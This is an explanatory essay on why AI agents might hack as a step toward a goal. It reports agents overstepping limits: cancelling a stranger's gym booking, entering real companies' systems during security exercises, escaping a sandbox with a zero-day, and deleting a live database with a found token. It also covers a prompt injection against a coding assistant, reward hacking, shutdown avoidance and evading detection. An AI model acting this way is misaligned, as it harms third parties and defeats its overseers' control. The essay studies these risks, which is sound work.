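# Why an AI agent might hack to reach its goal, and whether current models are able to

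## What it means for an AI agent to hack as a step toward a goal

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that takes many steps on its own to complete a task. People use agents to write software, sort email and make bookings. During 2026, several companies and at least one private user reported that agents had broken into computer systems while working on a task, which in some cases had nothing to do with security. Researchers who study these events ask whether agents choose to break in, whether they have the skill to do it, and whether their surroundings give them the chance.

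A small case from Australia shows the pattern. Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, wanted places in gym classes that fill up quickly. He gave the task to an agent that he ran through OpenClaw, a popular program that connects a language model to a person's accounts and apps. ABC News in Australia reported the story on 10 August 2026. *Incident 1642* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the events to 30 April and names the model as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

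The agent found that the gym's booking software accepted reservations far outside the normal window, and it booked classes months ahead. Bird was also fourth on a waitlist, and he asked whether the agent could move him up. Information Age reported that the agent tried cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and the cancellation went through, which moved Bird up to third. He told the agent to put the stranger back, but it could not. Bird then had it write to the software provider about the flaw.

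The goal was a place in a class, and the obstacles were first the booking window and then the three people ahead of Bird in the queue. The flaw was what security specialists call broken object level authorization. Gulf News' *Who is responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* explains that software with this flaw does not verify that a user has permission to change someone else's data. The unauthorized step was cancelling a stranger's booking. Bird had no right to do this, so he could not have passed that right on to his agent. His request did not make removing the stranger a goal in itself. The cancellation was an instrumental step, something an agent does because it helps to reach a goal. Some theorists hold that a wide range of final goals make the same intermediate steps useful, a claim they call instrumental convergence.

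The case rests on Bird's own account and the chat messages he shared. Information Age noted that many readers doubted it because his company sells AI products, and SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*, a reprint of a BBC report, adds that he declined an interview and deleted his blog post about the episode. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published advice a day after the ABC story, but the advice (ASD, 2026) repeats the ABC's account without adding findings of its own. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading developers usually reject such behaviour. The story helps show how the parts fit together, but not how often agents act this way.

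### How an agent works, and what its training rewards

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A person makes it into an agent by giving it instructions and access to tools (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*). A program called a harness then runs a loop. It sends the model the instructions and a record of everything so far, and the model replies with an action, such as a request to open a page or run a command. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the record, and sends the longer record back to the model for its next action. The loop ends when the model signals that the task is finished or when time runs out.

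Instructions and enforcement can each hold an agent back in this loop. The instructions may tell it to leave other customers' bookings alone, but the model may not follow them. With enforcement, the harness or the outside system refuses the action whatever the model outputs. In the gym case, the booking software accepted the cancellation, and no published account mentions an instruction against it.

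Training can also reinforce forbidden steps. Developers first train a model on large amounts of text and later use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and the training procedure makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. In many of these tasks, the score depends only on the result, such as whether the code passes its tests or the answer matches the key. Unless the designer also checks how the model reached the result, an attempt that used a forbidden step earns the same score as an honest one, and training makes that step more likely too.

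An agent has more reason to hack when no permitted route can complete its task. If only a finished result counts, an agent that stops and reports the obstacle gets no credit, while one that gets around a restriction may get full marks. Tuquero writes that developers train some agents to be highly persistent and sometimes give them impossible tasks, and that some of those agents looked for ways to cheat, including unauthorized access. eSecurity Planet reports in *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, observed its own agents persisting with tasks that appeared impossible and is changing its training to teach agents to stop.

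### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, but "reward hacking" is a machine learning term for behavior that, despite the name, need not involve breaking into anything.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion (hacking) | Gaining access to a system, account or data beyond what one has authorization to use | Bird's agent altered a reservation that belonged to another gym member. |
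| Authorized scope | The systems and methods that an agent's instructions permit it to use | A tester permits an agent to attack one named machine and no other. |
| Sandbox | An isolated computer environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems | A company runs a coding test on a machine with no route to the internet. |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone bypass a system's security | The gym's software did not check who owned a reservation before cancelling it. |
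| Exploit | A working way to use a vulnerability | Bird's agent had an exploit once it had a cancellation request that the software accepted. |
| Zero-day | A vulnerability unknown to the software's maker when someone uses it | An intruder enters through a flaw for which the maker has not yet had any reason to write a repair. |
| Stolen credential | A password, key or token that someone uses without its owner's permission | An agent finds an employee's password in a public file and logs in with it. |
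| Privilege escalation | Turning limited access into more powerful access | An agent with an ordinary user account obtains an administrator's powers. |
| Reward hacking | Earning a high score in a way the designer of the task did not intend | An agent finds the answer key to a test and copies it. |

One event can involve several of these. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a zero-day to leave their sandbox as a step toward attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack took place during tests of the models' hacking skill. ASD uses another term, specification gaming, for shortcuts that technically achieve an objective but conflict with the user's intention. The term covers reward hacking and also cases like the gym, where nobody was scoring the agent.

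### Ordered, mistaken and knowing intrusion

The conclusions we can draw about an agent from a break-in depend heavily on what it was instructed to do and what information it had about the target. News reports tend to group all break-ins by agents together.

Sometimes a person orders the attack. A criminal may tell an agent to break into a company, or a tester may tell it to break into a practice machine. An outsider may also hijack someone else's agent and give the order. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attacker who planted an instruction for Cline, an AI coding assistant, inside what looked like a performance report. With the help of further vulnerabilities, the attacker got a malicious package into Cline's official update. Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, expects people to deploy groups of attacking agents on purpose in the near future, according to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents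 expose dark side of machine autonomy*. Ordered attacks can do great harm, but the person giving the order has already chosen intrusion, so the agent's part in it is evidence of its skill and readiness to obey.

In other cases the agent wrongly treats a target as within scope. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organizations during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester hides secret information on a machine and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. When the models came across real companies, they mostly treated them as part of the exercise. Anthropic judges the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of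 the models' alignment, meaning their fit with human intentions. The company has an interest in that conclusion, though the false statement in the instructions does support it.

Mistakes about scope also happen outside security tests. In *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Ticong (2026) relays a founder's account of a coding agent that found an access token in an unrelated file and then deleted a live database and its backups. The token worked, but that did not prove the agent had permission. An agent that mistakes access for permission can do serious damage without planning to break a rule.

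An agent may also cross a boundary it knows about. Here, "knows" means that the agent had the relevant information and that its written reasoning or later behaviour shows it took the information in. The word need not imply consciousness. Only this kind of case is a clear example of hacking chosen as a step toward a goal. The agent had a permitted option, even if that was only to stop and report failure, and it took the forbidden one because doing so served the task.

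Anthropic's incidents show that it can be hard to tell knowing intrusion from a mistake. In four runs against the same company, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognized in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them. This looks like knowing intrusion, but Anthropic also writes that the model continued because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge. Its post gives this explanation for two of the runs in one passage and for all four in another. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, reasoned early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then argued its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation and continued. Such a false belief is a weaker excuse than one that comes from the instructions, because the model had the correct answer and abandoned it. A third, an internal research model, concluded late in its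 run that its target was real and stopped.

Getting around a barrier also does not prove that an agent saw it as a limit on its task. Barriers in a hacking test are often part of the puzzle, and Fortune (2026) argued that OpenAI's models may not have counted their search for test answers in Hugging Face's systems as cheating. The counterargument is that an agent that works hard to get past a control has at least detected it. Determining whether the agent also recognized the control as a limit on its task, rather than another obstacle within it, requires checking its instructions and reasoning record.

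Bird's agent falls somewhere between not realizing an action is off limits and knowing that it is. In a message quoted by SigmaLive, the agent told him that the software had no checks on cancelling "other people's reservations", so it knew it was about to cancel someone else's booking. It called the cancellation a test. Without a stated rule or a fuller record of its reasoning, nobody can tell whether it also knew that the test was off limits.

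### Propensity, capability and opportunity

Even a well-documented knowing intrusion leaves open how likely the next one is. That depends on propensity (how often an agent takes a kind of action when it could do otherwise), capability (what it can do when it tries) and opportunity (the access, time, tools and security gaps that its surroundings give it). For a single run of an agent, elementary probability ties them together:

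P(successful intrusion) = P(opening) × P(attempt, given an opening) × P(success, given an attempt and an opening)

The factors on the right correspond roughly to opportunity, propensity and capability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opening exists in 1% of runs, the agent tries it in 10% of those, and half of the attempts succeed. Intrusions then occur in one run in 2,000. An observer who sees only that number might conclude that the agent hardly ever chooses to hack, even though it does so in one in ten of the runs where it has the chance. The factors also influence one another. A more skilled agent can use openings that a weaker one would miss, so the first factor may rise with capability even if the surroundings stay the same.

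Evidence about an agent's propensity to hack has to come from repeated trials in which an intrusion is possible, a permitted alternative exists, and nobody has ordered the attack. The experimenter counts how often the agent chooses each option, then varies the instructions to see what changes the rate. Incident reports seldom allow this because they list intrusions but omit the occasions when an agent could have intruded and did not. Anthropic's review is unusual in giving the total number of test runs. It found unauthorized access in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. This rate still doesn't measure propensity, because Anthropic did not say how many runs had a real target within reach, and the exercises told the models to attack something. Anthropic also warns against treating the three models' different reactions as a controlled comparison.

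Testing capability calls for almost the opposite design, in which the tester orders the attack and tries to get the agent's best performance. The target may be a single challenge or a cyber range, which is a simulated network built for practicing or testing attacks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the company switches off the filters that block dangerous requests during such tests to estimate the most that a model can do. Success shows that the agent can attack that target, but failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because better tools or more time might have changed the result. A high score also doesn't show that the agent would attack without being told to.

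The skill an intrusion takes depends on the target. Anthropic found that its models had got into the three organizations with basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. The gym's software lacked an elementary check. Investigators assess opportunity by examining which networks the agent could reach, what its credentials allowed, which flaws were present, and whether anyone was watching. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the "real risk" in the gym case lay in fragile infrastructure more than in rogue AI alone. That is a fair explanation of how the stranger lost a place in the queue, but it doesn't explain why the agent tried the cancellation.

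Results from one setting also carry over poorly to another. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* states that security tests are unusually likely to produce the behaviour seen in its incidents. It adds that Anthropic gives outside testers models with reduced safeguards, while its generally released models run with filters that block prohibited cyber activity. A model that breaks in during such a test may therefore be less likely to do so for an ordinary customer. However, Bird was an ordinary customer, and by his account a request about a gym class was enough to lead to a break-in.

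## The argument that a goal can make intrusion worthwhile

Well before anyone had built an AI agent that could break into computers, theorists predicted that agents would do so. They started from an ordinary goal and worked out which steps would help an agent reach it, without assuming that the agent was malicious or had been told to attack.

### The classic statements

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with harmless goals may still cause harm. In his view, sufficiently advanced systems of any design would share certain "drives", or tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", including protecting themselves, improving themselves and acquiring resources.

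Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that more computing power would help the robot play better, and more money would buy it chess books and tutors. The goal gives the robot no reason to avoid taking these things from other people, so it "motivates harmful activities like breaking into computers and robbing banks". In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he predicted that the robot would also break into other machines to copy itself. Copies protect the robot's goal because they could keep winning games if someone unplugged the original.

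In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into two general theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent agent need not care about other people's property. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate aims, because those aims help with a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He avoided calling these aims "drives" because the word suggests an urge, and he pointed out that most people have a reason to file a tax return but wouldn't be said to have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise have a reason to hack without feeling any urge to.

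Bostrom doesn't discuss computer intrusion, and he warns that his thesis predicts an agent's intermediate aims rather than its specific actions. Some extra premises are needed to get from "acquire resources" to "break into this server". One of them comes from Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website about AI alignment. It isn't enough for a strategy to be better than doing nothing, because the strategy also has to beat the alternatives. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. Applied to hacking, the full argument runs as follows:

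1. The agent chooses the option that it expects to serve its goal best.
2. An intrusion would make the agent more likely to reach its goal.
3. The agent notices this option and is able to carry it out.
4. No permitted option serves the goal as well, even after the agent subtracts the risks and costs of intrusion.
5. The goal gives little or no weight to staying within authorized scope.
6. Therefore, the agent will choose intrusion.

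The conclusion follows easily if all five premises are true at once. The dispute is over how often that happens.

Omohundro defended the first premise with a theorem from economics, which shows that an agent is open to exploitation unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for the agent, and expected utility is its average, weighted by how likely each outcome is. In his illustration, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste money. He thought that a self-improving system would find such flaws in itself and remove them. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his paper, identifies this as a key assumption that the theorem does not directly establish. Bostrom conceded that an agent which never expects to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having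 some incoherent beliefs. The hacking argument only requires an agent that favours whatever gets the task done, even if it isn't perfectly rational, and training that rewards results alone can produce that habit.

Other critics accept that resources are useful but deny that agents will therefore pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that something would help with many goals from the claim that many agents would pursue it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow) makes a similar point about time and risk. Being a billionaire might be useful to Gallow, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and might fail.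 Thorstad's example challenges the premise that the agent's goals don't include staying within its authorization, while Gallow's challenges the premise that intrusion is worth the time and risk. Neither shows that these premises are always false, but anyone who predicts a break-in has to defend them for the particular agent and task.

### Two routes to a break-in

An agent might hack a system because it blocks a specific task. This is the obstacle route, which Bird's agent took when it cancelled a stranger's reservation. An agent might also take the resource route, gathering passwords, computing power and network access because they would help with almost any task, including tasks it hasn't received yet.

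Omohundro and Bostrom mostly argue that an agent might hack to gain resources. The chess robot breaks into other computers to use their processing power, though those computers weren't stopping it from playing. Bostrom writes that extra computing power could let an agent run faster and for longer, and that even an agent with a modest goal might use it. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could use spare resources to keep rechecking its count, as long as it could get them without giving anything up and had nothing better to do. Passwords could be useful for a similar reason, since they are information that gives an agent more choices. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists both information and keeping one's options open among the aims that theorists have proposed as convergent.

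Among the classic texts, a passage in Omohundro's talk comes closest to the obstacle route. He said that if designers put up barriers to stop a system that is trying to rewrite its own code, the system "will treat any barriers as problems to solve". He was speaking about self-improvement, but the same reasoning would apply to a login page.

The resource route requires much stronger assumptions. The agent has to expect future uses for what it gathers. Arbital notes that an agent also won't see computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more of its goals when it runs on more hardware. According to the article, the machine learning systems of 2016 were well short of this. The article adds, however, that if a system does better whenever it has more computing power, training may reinforce the steps that obtained the power, even if the system never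 worked out why they helped.

The length of the task also matters. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would be irrational for this agent because it would delay the milk. Gallow also models an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources, but he does find a bias toward choices that leave more options open later. Other researchers have tried to prove a broader tendency in what they call power-seeking theorems.

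Even an agent with a good reason to gather resources may have no reason to steal them. An Arbital article compares "acquire resources" with the narrower plan "acquire resources by mining them using pickaxes". The narrower the plan, the more likely it is that a better one exists. Hacking is a narrow plan, and an agent that needs more computing power could often rent it or ask its user. This may not hold for every agent, since the article also says that a superintelligence that could get far more by ignoring property rights would not find it useful to respect them. But that hypothetical agent is powerful enough to face no serious opposition, unlike a booking assistant.

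The obstacle route avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose the milk agent finds the store's door locked. Getting past the lock would serve its goal directly, and the hurry that made hoarding pointless makes breaking in more attractive. The agent doesn't need a long-term plan or an understanding of itself as a program, and the argument doesn't depend on the same step helping with other goals. These weaker assumptions support a weaker conclusion. The argument predicts break-ins where something blocks a task and the agent can find a way around it, but it gives no reason to expect an agent to accumulate power for its own future use.

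It can be hard to tell afterwards why an agent hacked. For example, an agent may collect passwords because they would be useful in general, or because it needs to get into one locked system and doesn't know which password will work. An investigator who finds the stolen passwords would need to know what the agent was trying to do when it took them.

### A worked example

As an example with invented figures, suppose that completing a task is worth 1 to an agent and failing is worth 0. A permitted route succeeds 70% of the time and carries no penalty. An intrusion succeeds 80% of the time but carries an expected penalty of 0.20, which reflects the chance that someone catches the agent and what happens if they do. The agent can also stop and report that it failed.

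| Situation | Permitted route | Intrusion | Stop and report | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The permitted route is open | 0.70 | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0 | Permitted route |
| The permitted route is blocked | Unavailable | 0.60 | 0 | Intrusion |
| The permitted route is blocked, and the goal includes a penalty of 1 for unauthorized access | Unavailable | 0.60 − 1 = −0.40 | 0 | Stop and report |

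The agent has the same goal in the first two rows. It takes the permitted route in the first because that route yields more, and it hacks in the second because that route is closed. In the third row a penalty stops it from hacking, and any penalty above 0.60 would have done the same. A tester who watched the agent only on tasks with a workable permitted route could easily conclude that it respects limits. Researchers have since measured what agents do when the permitted route is blocked.

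Besides changing the penalty, a developer could raise the value of an honest report of failure, which is zero in the table. If it were 0.65, the agent would stop in the second row even with no penalty. OpenAI's plan to teach its agents to stop when a task appears impossible would work this way if it rewards stopping.

The table also assumes that the agent has thought of the intrusion. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, summarizes Omohundro as claiming that a goal-seeking system's goals will always justify the means. A conventional chess program is a poor example of such a system because it searches only through legal chess moves, so a break-in is never among its options, however much it might help the program win. An agent with a command line is different because its designer has not listed in advance everything it could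 type.

Bostrom argues that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize the steps that would serve their goals. This makes good behaviour in a weaker agent hard to interpret. An agent that stops when its permitted route is blocked may be respecting a limit, or it may have failed to notice a way around the block. In the second case, a more capable agent with the same goal and values would hack instead of stopping.

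The agent's choice also depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Suppose the expected loss of 0.20 comes from a 25% chance of being caught and a loss of 0.80 if that happens. If the agent's estimate of that chance falls to 10%, the expected loss drops to 0.08 and the intrusion is worth 0.72. That is more than the permitted route's 0.70, so the agent now hacks even though it has a good permitted option. An agent like this behaves well only while it believes people are watching closely. Bostrom warns more generally against relying on instrumental reasons to keep an agent safe, because its behaviour can change abruptly when cooperation no longer serves its goals.

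For the same reason, what triggers the penalty matters. In the third row, the agent loses 1 for any unauthorized access, whether or not anyone finds out. If it loses 1 only when caught, and has a 25% chance of being caught, the average penalty is 0.25. Intrusion then has an expected value of 0.35, which is higher than the value of stopping. Developers who punish only the violations they detect may therefore teach an agent to avoid detection rather than intrusion.

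### Writing "stay in scope" into the goal

The third row suggests an easy solution, including authorization in the goal. Omohundro recommended something similar. He wanted designers to add "prosocial terms" to a system's utility function, with laws and enforcement as a backup. His prediction about the chess robot applied only if nobody had done this. Whether designers can write a limit that covers the cases that matter is a harder question.

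People who give an agent a goal can easily leave something out. According to *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), pursuing a goal that omits some of what people care about can produce results that are arbitrarily bad when judged by a goal that includes it. Thorstad describes a simple case in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see. The agent put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Someone who asks an agent to book a gym class is unlikely to add that it mustn't cancel strangers' bookings, because most people wouldn't think of that.

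Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains why adding a ban each time an agent does something unacceptable tends to fail. In its example, programmers build an AI to make people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. They add a penalty for heroin, and it switches to cocaine. They ban a list of drugs, and it begins to research a new one. After they ban it from forcing drugs on anyone, it plans to build a separate machine to do so. The AI searches for the option that scores highest, and after each ban the best remaining option is usually very similar to the one just banned. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the AI probably valued the forbidden behaviour highly to begin with, which is why it keeps returning to similar behaviour.

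The same could happen with rules about hacking. A rule against guessing passwords would not cover the coding agent that deleted a database with a token it had found, and a further rule against using other people's tokens would not cover Bird's agent, which needed no token. According to Arbital's article, the problem arises when an agent searches for whatever meets its goal in a setting too complicated for anyone to list all the bad options. In tic-tac-toe, a designer could ban a particular square without worrying about what the program would do instead, but most computer networks are complicated enough for the problem to arise.

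Arbital recommends listing what an agent may do rather than what it may not. An instruction to "stay in scope" can work this way if the scope lists the permitted systems and methods and everything else is off limits. This is a much better rule than a series of bans because it forbids new forms of attack from the start. The agent still has to judge correctly whether the system it has reached is on the list. Anthropic's models mostly misjudged this in the security exercises that reached real companies.

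Uncertainty about scope can also weaken a penalty. In the third row of the table, if the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that the access is authorized, the expected penalty falls from 1 to 0.50. The intrusion is then worth 0.10, so the agent goes ahead, even though nothing is wrong with its goal. Pressure to finish gives an agent a reason to resolve this kind of uncertainty in its own favor.

The penalty in the table outweighs a task worth 1, but if the task is worth more than 1.5, intrusion becomes the best choice again, even if the agent is certain that it is unauthorized. A designer could avoid this with an absolute rule that no task is important enough to break. But almost any action has some tiny chance of being unauthorized, and an agent that refused every such risk could hardly open a web page. To make the rule workable, the designer has to specify how sure the agent must be that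 an action is authorized, and when it should stop and ask.

It also matters whether the rule is part of the agent's goal or only an obstacle to it. Suppose a company tells an agent to finish a task and separately blocks its access to certain servers. If the agent cares only about the task, the block is one more thing to get around. Omohundro was pessimistic about such restrictions, at least for very capable systems: "There are a million ways to get around constraints." He imagined designers giving a system a revulsion to changing its own code, and the system building a second system to make the changes for it.

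The rule in his example is too narrow. The system objects to changing its code directly, but not to the result. If it had objected to the result, building a helper would have been no better than making the change itself. Bostrom's argument about goals also offers some reassurance. An agent has a reason to keep its final goals intact, so if those goals included respect for authorization, it would have a reason to protect that respect. By the same logic, an agent without that goal would have a reason to resist a developer who tried to add it later.

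### The case that trained agents absorb such limits

Much of this assumes that designers write a goal as an explicit formula, which the agent then maximizes. In a comment below Arbital's article, a reader named Paul replies that nobody is likely to build a useful system that way. He calls it "totally doomed" to design a system that maximizes something and rules out bad solutions with improvised penalties, and he expects sensible developers to choose a different design. He agrees that patching a badly chosen goal won't work, but he doubts that advanced AI will have such a goal.

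Thorstad uses this to argue for optimism about language models. Designers of a simple game-playing agent have to reduce what they want to a score, which is the agent's only information about their wishes. A language model learns from text that covers nearly every area of human life, including what people mean when they ask for something and what they would object to. Someone who asks such a model to book a class doesn't have to explain that other customers' reservations are off limits. Thorstad also argues that mistakes about goals should become rarer as systems train in a wider range of situations, much as they do in people.

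Thorstad tried this on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best available. He used a thought experiment from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. He gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked if it would consider infecting everyone. It answered that it would not, because it would aim to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

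The way developers train these models is another reason to expect restraint. They commonly use reinforcement learning with a constraint that keeps the model's behaviour close to that of an earlier, more familiar version, which *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls a base policy. If the earlier version rarely broke into anything, the constraint should make it harder for the model to drift into hacking, even when hacking would earn a higher score. The paper notes that the constraint also limits how much the model can gain from reinforcement learning, so developers who want better results have a reason to loosen it.

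Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence about agents. He asked about an atrocity, which almost any model would recognize as wrong, and GPT-4o only had to answer a question. It had no tools and no task that refusing would leave unfinished. Unauthorized access is often a much smaller and less obvious wrong, and an agent may come across the opportunity after hours of failed attempts. An agent can also know about a limit and give it too little weight. Claude Mythos 5 recognized the limit early in its run and then reasoned its way past it.

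## Whether the argument carries over to trained language models

An agent that reasons about its goal and decides to bypass a limit closely resembles the agent Omohundro and Bostrom imagined. But a language model's behaviour comes from training, which could produce break-ins without any reasoning about goals. Several researchers have tried to prove that the classic argument applies to a wide range of agents, including trained ones, but philosophers dispute how much the proofs show.

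### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the main formal result. It concerns an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function assigns each state a reward, and an optimal agent moves so as to get the most reward over time.

Suppose such an agent can go left to a single end state, or right to a junction where it can choose among three. It stays permanently in the end state it reaches. If we draw the values of the four end states independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Three of the four are on the right, so a patient agent goes right for three-quarters of its possible goals, although none of those goals includes having options.

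Shuffling gives the same answer. Any four different values, such as 10, 5, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Six of these put the 10 on the left, and the other 18 put it on the right. Turner and colleagues' proof relies on shuffles like these, so it doesn't depend on a particular distribution. When they write that "most reward functions" favour keeping options open, they mean that, for any starting values, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. "Most" here doesn't refer to the goals that people would actually give an agent.

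They define an agent's power in a state *s* as its average ability to achieve its goals from there:

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over possible goals, of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here V(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If values range evenly from 0 to 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, while a state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3. An agent with a γ of zero considers only its next step, so it has no reason to want options, and in the example it is equally likely to go left or right.

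Turner and colleagues apply the theorem mainly to shutdown, which they treat as a state the agent can't leave. In Pac-Man, running into a ghost ends the game, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Most other reward functions for the game would also favour staying alive.

Taking an administrator credential could correspond to the right-hand choice. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome with its ordinary account and any of three others with the credential. Taking the credential is then the better choice for three-quarters of possible goals. But if the theft sets off an alarm and the security team disconnects the agent, disconnection is the only outcome the credential leads to, and taking it no longer has an advantage. If, with the alarm still in place, the ordinary account offered two outcomes instead of one, leaving the credential alone would be better for two-thirds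 of goals.

The agent might get caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that the values of outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that getting caught is worth 0. Averaged over goals, the ordinary outcome is worth 0.50 and the best of the three others is worth 0.75. If the chance of getting caught is *q*, taking the credential is worth (1 − *q*) × 0.75 on average, which is less than the ordinary outcome when *q* is above one-third. Whether a credential adds to an agent's options or puts them at risk depends on the network's defences, which the theorem doesn't cover.

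### From optimal agents to trained ones

The theorem assumes that the agent behaves optimally and can see all of a finite environment. It also counts every shuffled goal equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in most real tasks the agent can't see everything, and that even superhuman trained systems rarely behave optimally in complicated environments. They added that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so real goals aren't random. They expected their main conclusions to hold more widely but didn't prove it.

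Alexander Turner, the lead author, later said that focusing on optimal behaviour is a misleading way to think about alignment. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) point out that a trained agent need not be even approximately optimal for its reward. They replace optimality with a weaker condition called retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

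In the left-right example, suppose a training process produces an agent that goes left because the left end state has the highest value. Swapping that value with the value of any of the three end states on the right would produce an agent that goes right. Each reward that leads left has three such swaps, so more rewards lead right than left. This version of the argument covers many imperfect agents, but it still counts the settings developers could choose rather than those they do.

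Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training could have produced, meaning every goal for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which earlier researchers had trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level. Two kinds of goal fit that training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

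Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. Training didn't constrain the values of states the agent never visited, so shuffling those values gives another goal that fits the training equally well. If the agent can reach *n* states it could keep returning to, and it cares enough about later rewards, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states the share is at least 75%, as in the left-right example, and with 99 it is at least 99%.

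The proof depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list and hope others will relax. The agent must have learned a goal at all, training must pick that goal at random from those compatible with it, and the agent must be unable to return from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The random choice looks especially doubtful for a language model. A model that reaches an unfamiliar server has read about many other servers and who may use them, and it probably applies some of that to the new one. The CoinRun agent didn't behave as though it had a random goal either, since in the altered levels it went where it had always gone in training.

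### How well the objections hold up

Gallow also starts from random goals but gets much weaker results than Turner and colleagues. He proves that in a one-off choice between two acts, randomly chosen desires are as likely to favour one as the other. An agent with such desires, making a single decision about whether to break in, would be as likely to do it as not. When there are three or more acts, Gallow finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance. He measures this by adding the squares of the probabilities of each possible outcome and taking the square root. An act with one certain outcome scores 1, and an act with four equally likely outcomes scores 0.5. The bias can be small. In his illustration with three acts, their chances of selection are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The bias would count slightly against an intrusion with unpredictable consequences.

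These results differ partly because they define outcomes differently. Gallow's agent can care about how something happened as well as what happened, so finishing a task with a stolen password and finishing it without one are different outcomes, and the agent may prefer either. A model that includes only whether the task got done leaves out the distinction that would stop an honest agent from hacking.

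Gallow agrees with Bostrom that agents with random desires have some bias toward keeping those desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes this, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, developers have less reason to fear that an agent will resist correction, but also less reason to trust that an agent which respects authorization will try to preserve that value.

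Random goals matter much less on the obstacle route, because the user supplies the goal. Gallow calls it a fair concern that training an agent for a task makes it likely to want to do that task, though he sets this aside in his proofs. His results therefore weaken the prediction that agents will gather passwords and computing power for general use, but they hardly affect the prediction that an agent told to finish a job may break through whatever stops it.

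*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges the theorems, and Thorstad's 2026 paper raises three objections to the theorem by Turner and colleagues. One is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, but it is supposed to support the fear that AI will permanently disempower humanity. An agent could want to stay switched on without wanting to disempower humanity. This objection is strong against predictions of catastrophe but weak against predictions of hacking, because taking a credential requires far less ambition.

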